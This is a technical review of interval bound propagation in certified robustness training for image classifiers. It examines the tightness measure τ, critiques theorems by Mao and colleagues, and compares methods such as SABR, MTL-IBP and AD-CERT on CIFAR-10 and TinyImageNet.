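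Mao and colleagues checked the approximation by computing the true ratio with mixed-integer programming for small three-layer convolutional networks. For MNIST networks trained at ε = 0.05, the average relative error was below 0.5 percent at radii up to 0.05 and reached 2.2 percent at 0.1. For CIFAR-10 networks trained at ε = 0.005, the error stayed below 0.3 percent with PGD training, but local tightness was consistently about 1.2 percent too high with interval training.

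The largest perturbation radius in the CIFAR-10 tests is 0.01, which is below 8/255 (about 0.031), not above it as the paper states. The paper considers the results to hold even for large perturbations, but the tests stop well short of the radii at which interval training has its clearest advantage, 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The approximation could still be good at those radii, since typically only about 1 percent of neurons are unstable in networks with certified training, but these tests don't establish that.

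At random initialisation, adding ReLUs to a wide two-layer network increases τ by a factor of about √2, to 0.079 at width 500. About half of the hidden units are off for any given input, which halves the layer-wise radius. The optimal radius falls only by a factor of √2, because the sum of random signed terms grows with the square root of their number.

The 2024 version gives √2 as the exact factor, while the revised version shows that √2 is the limit for wide layers. With a single hidden unit, the factor is 1. Simulations on MNIST gave 1.417 for a fully connected network and 1.423 for a convolutional one, close to √2 ≈ 1.414. On a seven-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, initial τ fell polynomially with width and exponentially with depth, as predicted, both with and without ReLUs.

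### The theorem that interval training raises tightness

If training starts with τ near zero, something has to raise it before IBP can certify much. Mao and colleagues have a theorem, titled "IBP Training Increases Tightness", that is meant to show that the IBP loss does this. Let R(ε) be the average IBP loss of a deep linear network at radius ε, so that R(0) is its ordinary loss. The theorem concludes that

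∇(R(ε) − R(0)) · ∇τ ≤ 0,

where both gradients are with respect to the weights. The difference R(ε) − R(0) is the extra loss caused by the boxes. A small gradient step that reduces this extra loss therefore doesn't lower τ, to a first approximation.

This result is weaker than the title's claim. Training minimises R(ε), which includes both the ordinary loss and the extra loss, and reducing the ordinary loss could lower τ by more than reducing the extra loss raises it. The inequality also allows the product to be zero, in which case the extra loss has no effect on τ.

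Write W* for |W_L ⋯ W₁| and W† for |W_L| ⋯ |W₁|, the matrices in the two radius formulas. The revised theorem has five assumptions:

1. Every input coordinate lies between −1 and 1.
2. W* and W† are differentiable in the weights, and every entry of W† is positive.
3. W* = τW†, with the same number τ for every entry, and this remains true when the weights change slightly.
4. For every entry, ‖∇W*ᵢⱼ‖/W*ᵢⱼ ≤ c · ‖∇W†ᵢⱼ‖/W†ᵢⱼ for some c below 1. (The printed theorem has W* in the right-hand denominator, but the proof uses W†.)
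5. 2Mc(1 + c) ≤ 1 − c, where M is the largest row sum of W*.

The proof considers moving the weights in the direction that raises τ fastest. Since τ is W* divided by W†, it can rise because W* grows or W† shrinks. Under the fourth assumption, W* is less responsive than W† in relative terms, so W† must shrink. The IBP radii shrink with it, which reduces the extra loss. The logits at the unperturbed input also change, which could increase the extra loss, but the first and fifth assumptions keep this effect smaller than the reduction from the shrinking radii.

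Mao and colleagues' 2024 proof considered the radii but not the change in the logits. It had no fifth assumption and used c = ½. With the revised condition, c = ½ is small enough only if M is at most 1/3. No logit can exceed M in absolute value, so logit differences would then be at most 2/3, and a two-class loss could not fall below 0.41. For a network to separate two classes by a logit difference of 5, M must be at least 2.5, so c must be below about 0.15.

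The first two assumptions are mild. Scaled pixel values meet the first, and the second mainly excludes weights that are exactly zero, where the absolute value is not differentiable. The third is much stronger than requiring τ to be equal for every output. In the example with τ = 0.5, W* has the rows (2, 0) and (0, 2), while every entry of W† is 2. The ratio of the radii is 0.5 for both outputs, but the ratios of the entries of W* to those of W† are 1 and 0.

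The fourth assumption can't hold for any two-layer linear network whose weights can change independently. Since W*ᵢⱼ is |Σqᵢₖpₖⱼ|, its derivative with respect to qᵢₖ is pₖⱼ or −pₖⱼ. The derivative of W†ᵢⱼ = Σ|qᵢₖ||pₖⱼ| has the same absolute value, and the same is true for the derivatives with respect to pₖⱼ. The two gradients therefore have equal length, and the assumption reduces to W†ᵢⱼ ≤ c · W*ᵢⱼ, which is impossible because W†ᵢⱼ is never smaller than W*ᵢⱼ and c is below 1.

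Deeper networks can satisfy the fourth assumption, but not together with the third, at least if their weights are independent and every layer has two or more neurons:

1. Change only the weights that leave one input. The ratios W*ᵢⱼ/W†ᵢⱼ for all the other inputs stay the same, so by the third assumption the ratio for this input must stay the same too.
2. For a fixed pattern of signs, this ratio is one linear function of the changed weights divided by another. It can stay constant only if the coefficients are proportional, which means that the remaining layers satisfy the third assumption with the same τ.
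3. Repeat the argument for the remaining layers until only one is left. In a single layer W* and W† are equal, so τ = 1.
4. If τ stays at 1 under small changes, W* and W† have the same relative gradients, which contradicts the fourth assumption.

The theorem therefore does not apply to ordinary fully connected linear networks. This argument doesn't rule out networks with shared weights, such as convolutional ones, but they would still need the same ratio for every pair of pixel and class. Formalising the theorem in Lean doesn't solve this problem, because a proof checker confirms that a conclusion follows from its assumptions even if no network of interest meets them.

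A simpler argument shows that the IBP loss favours exact boxes. Suppose a linear network has inexact boxes and hidden layers at least as wide as the number of classes. A second network can apply the product matrix W_L ⋯ W₁ in its first layer and pass the result through the other layers unchanged. It computes the same function, so its ordinary loss is the same, but its boxes are exact, so no radius is larger than before and at least one is smaller. If IBP bounds each logit separately, as in the theorem, smaller radii mean a lower IBP loss, so the original network cannot minimise that loss.

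This argument needs none of the five assumptions, but it applies to the best weights, not to the path gradient descent takes towards them. The path matters because a gradient step can reduce the box width and τ together, as in the earlier example. The claim that interval training raises τ in practice therefore depends on measurements of trained networks rather than on the theorem.

### Box reconstruction and wide layers

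Another theorem by Mao and colleagues concerns layers narrower than the input. They observe that image data often has a low intrinsic dimension, meaning that realistic images vary in far fewer independent ways than their hundreds of pixels would allow. A narrow layer can therefore keep all the information in the data, but it may still make the interval bounds loose.

Suppose the data lie in a k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space. Let U be a matrix with k perpendicular columns of length 1 that span this subspace. A first layer Uᵀ compresses each input to k numbers and a second layer U expands it again. Every data point comes back unchanged. A box does not, because it extends in all d directions and most of its points lie outside the subspace. The output radii are

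optimal: |UUᵀ| ε, layer-wise: |U| |Uᵀ| ε.

The theorem gives the average radii when the subspace has a random orientation. The layer-wise radius is ckε, where c = 1/d + 2(d − 1)/(πd), which approaches 2/π, or about 0.64, as d grows. For fixed k and very large d, the optimal radius approaches

(2/√π) · Γ((k + 1)/2)/Γ(k/2) · ε,

which is about 0.8√k · ε for large k. With k = 100, the optimal box is about 8 times as wide as the input box and the layer-wise box about 64 times as wide. The ratio of the two is exactly τ(k), the value for a random two-layer network of width k. In simulations by Mao and colleagues, the layer-wise radius grew in proportion to k and the optimal radius more slowly, as predicted.

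The growth of the optimal box matters most because it depends only on the projection UUᵀ and is not an error of IBP. Choosing different columns for the same subspace can't reduce it, and even a method that computed the optimal output box exactly would return one much wider than the input box. If the layer is as wide as the input, both layers can be identity matrices, which leave every box unchanged.

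Wider networks start with a lower τ because more paths have conflicting signs, and Mao and colleagues found that τ was also lower after interval training. Even so, IBP could certify a larger share of training images for wider networks. Mao and colleagues prefer width to depth partly because depth lowers initial τ exponentially, while width lowers it only polynomially, so training has a smaller reduction to reverse in a wide network than in a deep one.

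The theorem supports wide layers only indirectly. The growth depends on how the subspace lies relative to the coordinate axes. If the data vary in only k of the pixels, a layer of width k can pass those pixels through without widening their intervals. A classifier also needs to keep only what distinguishes the classes, and it can discard directions in which the box is wide. A narrow layer may therefore do less harm in a classifier than in this reconstruction task.

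## What interval training does to networks and to clean accuracy

In a wide network with random weights, the IBP box is many times wider than the optimal box, so IBP can certify little until training narrows the gap. Mao and colleagues measured how much interval training narrows it by computing the local tightness τ of trained ReLU networks.

### Tightness and accuracy at different radii

In their main experiment, they trained a small three-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with IBP and with PGD, at radii from 0.00001 to 0.05 (about 13/255). They then tested each network at its training radius with a branch-and-bound verifier.

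With interval training, τ rose with the radius to 0.98, at which point the IBP box is only 2 percent wider than the optimal box. PGD training barely changed τ, so training on attacked inputs is not enough to make the boxes tight. Mao and colleagues take the rise as confirmation of their theorem that interval training increases τ, although its assumptions exclude ordinary fully connected networks.

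Clean accuracy fell severely as τ rose. Certified accuracy also fell at radii up to 0.005 (1.3/255). At radii of 0.01 (2.6/255) and above, certified accuracy rose despite the loss of clean accuracy, because the tighter boxes made the networks much easier to certify.

This change of sign makes sense because clean accuracy is an upper limit on certified accuracy. Interval training lowers that limit but brings certified accuracy closer to it. At a very small radius, few ReLUs are unstable, and branch and bound can certify a small network even if its interval boxes are loose. Tight boxes then add little certified accuracy, while interval training still reduces clean accuracy. At a larger radius, the verifier runs out of time on networks with loose boxes.

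The tipping point must also depend on network size, because a larger network has more ReLUs to split. De Palma could certify only 1.2 percent of the first 500 test images for a seven-layer network trained with PGD at 2/255 (0.008), with up to ten minutes per image.

### Depth and width

Mao and colleagues also used interval training at 2/255 on CIFAR-10 networks with 3 to 13 layers and recorded the share of training images that IBP could certify. This share peaked at seven layers and then dropped, even though a deeper network can compute more functions and so should fit the training images at least as well.

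Mao and colleagues conclude that the deepest networks are the most strongly regularised, meaning that training restricts their weights more than fitting the data requires. This fits the exponential fall of initial τ with depth. Overfitting can't explain the drop in accuracy, because it would raise accuracy on the training images. Looser boxes can't explain it either. τ fell quickly up to seven layers but rose again in deeper networks, so the boxes were getting tighter while accuracy fell. The experiment doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that 13-layer networks are harder to train by any method.

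The share of training images certified as robust kept rising as the seven-layer network was widened from half to 16 times its usual width, but the gains shrank.

With interval training, making the network two or four times as wide raised certified accuracy on test images by only 0.1 to 0.5 points in four of five settings on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. In the fifth, CIFAR-10 at 8/255, certified accuracy fell from 34.2 to 34.0 percent, although the paper states that width helped in all settings. Clean accuracy rose by less than half a point in every case. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, doubling the width raised it from 67.9 to 68.1 percent. If interval training lowered clean accuracy mainly by leaving the network with too few useful neurons, doubling the width should have raised it more.

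Widening a network has a larger effect when the network is narrow. Mao and colleagues trained fully connected networks with six hidden layers on MNIST at ε = 0.1. Increasing the width from 100 to 400 neurons per layer raised clean accuracy from 85.7 to 90.3 percent and certified accuracy from 67.7 to 79.9 percent, while τ fell from 0.87 to 0.80.

### Training methods compared on one architecture

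To find out whether a network needs tight boxes to be certifiable, we can look at methods that rely on intervals less or not at all. Three such methods combine attacks with relaxations:

- COLT, which Mislav Balunović and Martin Vechev introduced in 2020, uses no interval bounds. It encloses the values that a hidden layer can take in a tighter relaxation and runs attacks inside that region.
- IBP-R, a 2022 method by Alessandro De Palma and others, trains on attacked inputs and adds a weak penalty based on interval bounds.
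- SABR, also from 2022, trains on interval bounds for a smaller box around an attacked input.

Mao and colleagues compared them with PGD and interval training on a four-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10. Accuracies are in percent, and an asterisk marks figures they took from the literature.

| Method | ε | τ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2 | – |
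| COLT | 2/255 | 0.009 | 78.4* | 60.7* |
| IBP-R | 2/255 | 0.033 | 78.2* | 62.0* |
| SABR | 2/255 | 0.182 | 75.6 | 57.7 |
| IBP | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0 | 51.3 |
| PGD | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3 | – |
| COLT | 8/255 | 0.057 | 51.7* | 26.7* |
| IBP-R | 8/255 | 0.124 | 51.4* | 27.9* |
| SABR | 8/255 | 0.950 | 48.2 | 31.2 |
| IBP | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2 | 31.0 |

At 2/255, a network doesn't need nearly exact interval boxes to reach high certified accuracy. With τ = 0.009, COLT's boxes are about 110 times as wide as the optimal ones, yet its certified accuracy is 9.4 points higher than that of interval training, and its clean accuracy is 15.4 points higher. Its certificates must come from a verifier that uses tighter bounds than intervals. COLT's advantage is consistent with DeepZ's lead over IBP at small radii on MNIST.

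At 8/255, the two methods with τ of at least 0.95 certify the most images. IBP is 4.3 points ahead of COLT and 3.1 points ahead of IBP-R. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because the accuracies of COLT and IBP-R come from other papers, which may have used weaker verifiers. A stronger verifier could certify more images for the same COLT and IBP-R networks.

Clean accuracy falls as τ rises at both radii, which Mao and colleagues attribute to the tighter boxes. However, the fall is not proportional to the rise in τ. At 8/255, COLT has 17.6 points less clean accuracy than PGD, although its τ is only 0.057. SABR has a τ of 0.950 but only 3.5 points less clean accuracy than COLT. IBP is another 6.0 points lower, with almost the same τ as SABR. On these figures, most of the loss at 8/255 appears while the boxes are still far from exact, so tightness can't be its only cause.

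### Propagating a smaller box

SABR gives a cleaner test because one setting controls how much it relies on intervals. Mark Müller and colleagues introduced it in *Certified Training* (2022), whose subtitle is "Small Boxes are All You Need". For each training image, SABR works as follows:

1. Choose a ratio λ between 0 and 1. The small box will have radius ξ = λε.
2. Run PGD to find an input with high loss in the full box.
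3. Centre the small box on that input, and move it if necessary so that it lies entirely within the full box.
4. Push the small box through the network with IBP, and train on the resulting worst-case loss.

In the notation of *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (2024), adapted to the symbols used here, the loss is

L_SABR(x, ε, ξ) = max L_IBP(x′, ξ),

where x′ ranges over the box of radius ε − ξ around x. PGD only approximates this maximum. With λ = 1, the small box fills the full one and SABR is interval training. With λ = 0, the box shrinks to a point and SABR is PGD training.

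In the earlier network y = ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(a − b), with inputs between −1 and 1, the true maximum of y is 2 and IBP gives an upper bound of 4. With λ = 0.4, the small box has radius 0.4 and its centre can lie anywhere between −0.6 and 0.6 in each coordinate. The worst centre has a = 0.6, where IBP gives an upper bound of 2.8. For a general λ the bound is 2 + 2λ, which rises linearly from the true maximum at λ = 0 to the IBP bound at λ = 1. In the two-class example where the correct logit is 3.5, the loss at λ = 0.4 is 0.40, compared with a true worst-case loss of 0.20 and an IBP loss of 0.97.

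The SABR loss is not a guaranteed upper bound, because the small box leaves out most of the allowed inputs. If PGD starts at a = −0.6 and b = 0, both units are off and the attack never moves. IBP on the small box then gives an upper bound of 0.4 on y, far below the true maximum. This doesn't affect the certificates, since a verifier checks the full box after training.

Mao and colleagues varied λ on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network at 2/255. As they reduced it from 1, τ fell sharply, and both clean and certified accuracy rose until λ reached 0.4, where τ dropped below 0.5. Over this range, interval training made the boxes tighter than certification required. They found a weaker version of the same pattern with STAPS, which runs IBP through the first part of a network and attacks the rest. The more ReLU layers they left to the attack, the lower τ was and the higher both accuracies were.

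They then tested whether τ depends on the radius ε against which the network should be robust or on the radius ξ of the box that IBP propagates. They trained the three-layer network with three values of λ and many values of ε. τ followed ξ much more closely than ε. SABR with λ = 0.25 at ε = 8/255 should therefore produce about the same τ as interval training at ε = 2/255, since both propagate boxes of radius 2/255. The pattern was the same on MNIST, except at ε above 0.2.

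A calculation for linear networks suggests why. Take a two-class network and let s* and s† be the optimal and layer-wise radii of its logit difference for an input box of radius 1. Moving the centre of the small box can raise the logit difference by up to (ε − ξ)s*, and IBP adds ξs† for the small box itself. The true worst case is an increase of εs*. SABR therefore exceeds it by

(ε − ξ)s* + ξs† − εs* = ξ(s† − s*).

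This excess is the part of the bound that comes from inexact boxes, and ε does not appear in it. Training can lower the excess by bringing s† closer to s*, and a given reduction in that gap lowers it by an amount proportional to ξ. With interval training ξ equals ε, which is consistent with τ rising as the radius grows.

### Two claims of over-regularisation

Papers on certified training use over-regularisation to explain the faults of both tight relaxations and intervals. Zhang and colleagues conjectured that the tight relaxations in CAP cause it. Their hybrid CROWN-IBP scheme lowers β, the weight on the tighter bound, to 0 "to avoid the over-regularization problem", so they treated pure interval training as the solution. *Cross-Input Certified Training* instead attributes SABR's better accuracy to reducing the over-regularisation that intervals cause.

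These claims are compatible because they concern different restrictions. Zhang and colleagues observed that the weights stopped growing and then shrank under CAP at large radii. Mao and colleagues measured the tightness τ, which stays the same if all the weights shrink by the same factor. High tightness restricts how the signs of the weights combine, but not their size.

The claims are also based on comparisons with different baselines. Zhang and colleagues compared CAP with a scheme that ends in interval training, whereas Mao and colleagues compared interval training with PGD and methods that rely heavily on attacks. Interval training could restrict a network less than CAP does but more than PGD does. The clean accuracy results fit this order. At large radii, IBP has higher clean accuracy than DeepZ in all six settings of the main comparison by Jovanović and colleagues, but it has the lowest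 clean accuracy of the five methods in the table above.

The conjecture about CAP is one of several explanations for why tight relaxations do worse at large radii. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* suggests nearly the opposite, that CROWN restricts the network too little at these radii. Measuring τ and the size of the weights on networks trained with DeepZ or CROWN would help to decide between these two explanations, but Mao and colleagues included no such network. IBP certifies almost no images on most networks trained with these two relaxations, which suggests that these networks have low τ.

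Zhang and colleagues recommended keeping β at 1 for small radii and lowering it to 0 for large ones, and a large tuning study has since confirmed this. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, let an optimizer choose the final β together with the other training settings. On CIFAR-10, the best networks kept a higher β at 2/255 but needed a final β close to 0 at 8/255. The explanations above and the account based on optimization difficulties all predict this result, so it isn't evidence for one over another.

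Some tightening of interval bounds happens without certified training. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, found that the IBP loss of networks trained with PGD on CIFAR-10 falls as the training radius grows. They attribute this to multi-step attacks making the network closer to linear around each input. In the table above, the τ of PGD-trained networks also rises with the radius, though only from 0.001 to 0.007.

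They also report that at large radii on CIFAR-10, pure interval training gave better accuracy under attack than a strong ten-step PGD baseline, but only when the network was shallow and was trained for a long time. The restrictions that intervals impose can therefore make a network more robust as well as easier to certify.

### The loss of accuracy in 2026

The best current methods, such as MTL-IBP, combine IBP with attacks, which reduces IBP's influence. Two methods from 2026 also use a teacher, a PGD-trained network that has high clean accuracy but is very hard to certify. The student, the network to be certified, has the same architecture as the teacher and learns partly by imitating it.

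De Palma's method, CC-Dist, makes the student imitate the teacher's last hidden layer. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, proposed AD-CERT, which compares the class probabilities of the two networks instead. Its loss is

(1 − α) · KL(teacher on x, student on x_adv) + α · L_IBP,

where x_adv is the attacked input and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. The student thus learns to respond to an attacked image as the teacher responds to the clean one.

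The next table gives the clean and certified accuracy, in percent, that Melis and colleagues list for seven-layer networks. SortNet, which is not a ReLU network, is built so that no output can change by more than the largest change to any input coordinate. This makes it easy to certify without a relaxation.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255: clean | certified | CIFAR-10, 8/255: clean | certified | TinyImageNet, 1/255: clean | certified |
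|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.5 | 56.0 | 48.5 | 35.3 | 26.8 | 19.8 |
| SABR | 77.9 | 63.6 | 52.7 | 35.3 | 30.6 | 21.0 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8 | 64.4 | 54.3 | 35.4 | 36.0 | 27.7 |
| CC-Dist | 81.6 | 64.6 | 55.1 | 35.5 | 43.8 | 27.9 |
| AD-CERT | 79.2 | 65.1 | 53.7 | 35.8 | 40.1 | 28.2 |
| SortNet | 67.7 | 56.9 | 54.8 | 40.4 | 25.7 | 18.2 |

At the small radii, pure interval training is now far behind AD-CERT in both clean and certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, AD-CERT's clean accuracy is 11.7 points higher and its certified accuracy is 9.1 points higher. On TinyImageNet, the differences are 13.3 and 8.4 points.

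A very small weight α on the IBP loss is enough at these radii. On TinyImageNet, Melis and colleagues tried values of α between 0.0005 and 0.05. As α fell, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then dropped sharply. IBP can still have a large effect when α is small, because the IBP loss of a network with loose boxes can be very large.

At 8/255, the newer methods have improved clean accuracy, but hardly any have improved certified accuracy. AD-CERT's certified accuracy is only 0.6 points higher than IBP's, about as much as De Palma's results varied when he repeated the same training run. In his own comparison, over six runs at this radius, imitating a teacher raised average clean accuracy from 54.1 to 55.2 percent, but average certified accuracy barely changed, from 34.9 to 35.1 percent. At 2/255, imitating a teacher improved both measures by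 more than the uncertainty, clean accuracy from 79.8 to 81.6 percent and certified accuracy from 63.5 to 64.4 percent.

The next table compares the AD-CERT students with their teachers to show how much accuracy certifiable networks still lose. Accuracy under attack means accuracy against AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks.

| Dataset | ε | Clean, teacher | Clean, student | Under attack, teacher | Under attack, student | Certified, student |
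|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.5 | 99.3 | 99.0 | 98.6 | 98.5 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.4 | 98.9 | 93.8 | 94.6 | 94.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 88.7 | 79.2 | 72.4 | 68.4 | 65.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 73.6 | 53.7 | 42.0 | 36.7 | 35.8 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 46.8 | 40.1 | 33.2 | 31.1 | 28.2 |

On MNIST, little of the loss remains, and at ε = 0.3 the student is even more accurate under attack than its teacher. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the student's accuracy is almost 20 points below the teacher's on clean images but only 5.3 points below it under attack. The verifier certifies 35.8 percent of the images and attacks fail on 36.7 percent, so a perfect verifier could add at most 0.9 points, and any further gain at this radius would require a more robust network.

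Melis and colleagues could not certify any of the first ten images they tried for each teacher within 1,000 seconds. Ten images are too few to show that certified accuracy is near zero. De Palma used 500 images and certified none of them for his CIFAR-10 teacher at 8/255, but he certified 17.4 percent for his TinyImageNet teacher. The TinyImageNet student still did better, reaching 32.6 percent on the same images.

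### How much of the loss is a matter of tuning

Small differences between these methods depend heavily on how carefully researchers tune each one. When Melis and colleagues trained CC-Dist themselves, with the same teacher and settings as AD-CERT, its certified accuracy at 2/255 was 59.8 percent, compared with 64.6 percent in De Palma's paper. They acknowledge that more tuning could narrow this gap.

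Most papers also report a single network per method, which hides the trade-off between clean and certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues therefore compared each method's Pareto front, the set of networks that no other network found with that method beats on one measure without being worse on the other. For each method and benchmark, they used an optimiser to try 300 combinations of settings, estimated certified accuracy with fast incomplete verifiers, and then certified the most promising networks with branch and bound.

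For nearly all the published results, they found a network that was at least as good in both clean and certified accuracy and better in one. At 8/255, clean accuracy often rose while certified accuracy stayed about the same. The older methods improved a great deal. For example, the hybrid CROWN-IBP scheme's clean accuracy at 2/255 was almost 6 points above the best earlier result. Interval training improved when more of the weight stayed on the ordinary loss and the radius rose more slowly than in earlier work. Some of the accuracy loss that earlier papers attributed to intervals was therefore due to poor settings.

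Tuning didn't close the gap at small radii. When Kaulen and colleagues combined the Pareto fronts of all the methods for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and for TinyImageNet, only networks trained with SABR and MTL-IBP remained on the combined front. SABR was generally better where clean accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP gave the highest certified accuracy.

At 8/255, all four methods contributed to the combined front, and the differences between them were modest. IBP and CROWN-IBP gave the highest certified accuracy among networks with high clean accuracy, while SABR and MTL-IBP did better where certified accuracy was the priority. In the table of methods above, by contrast, IBP at 8/255 has about 5 to 7 points less clean accuracy than MTL-IBP and the two methods with teachers. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large radii has stalled since the first interval-trained networks.

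All these figures are probably too optimistic. Researchers commonly choose their settings by accuracy on the test images, and Kaulen and colleagues did the same in their main experiments to allow comparison. When they instead set aside a fifth of the training images for choosing settings, every front on CIFAR-10 was worse. Part of the drop could come from training on fewer images.

### Consequences for the two explanations

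These results don't affect the explanation based on optimization difficulties, because the newer methods all take their bounds from IBP. The methods change how strongly those bounds influence training, so these results don't show what would happen with CROWN or DeepZ bounds under the same conditions.

Interval training makes IBP nearly exact, which explains why such a loose relaxation can certify the networks it trains. But a network doesn't need exact boxes to be certifiable. At 2/255, COLT and IBP-R reach higher certified accuracy than interval training with a τ below 0.04, as long as a stronger verifier checks the finished network.

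At 8/255, tight boxes and high certified accuracy still occur together, but this doesn't show that one is necessary for the other. SortNet certifies 40.4 percent of the images at this radius, 4.6 points more than the best ReLU network in the table, and has higher clean accuracy than AD-CERT. Higher certified accuracy than ReLU networks have reached is therefore possible on these images. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at this radius. If he is right, replacing IBP with a tighter relaxation would not remove them.
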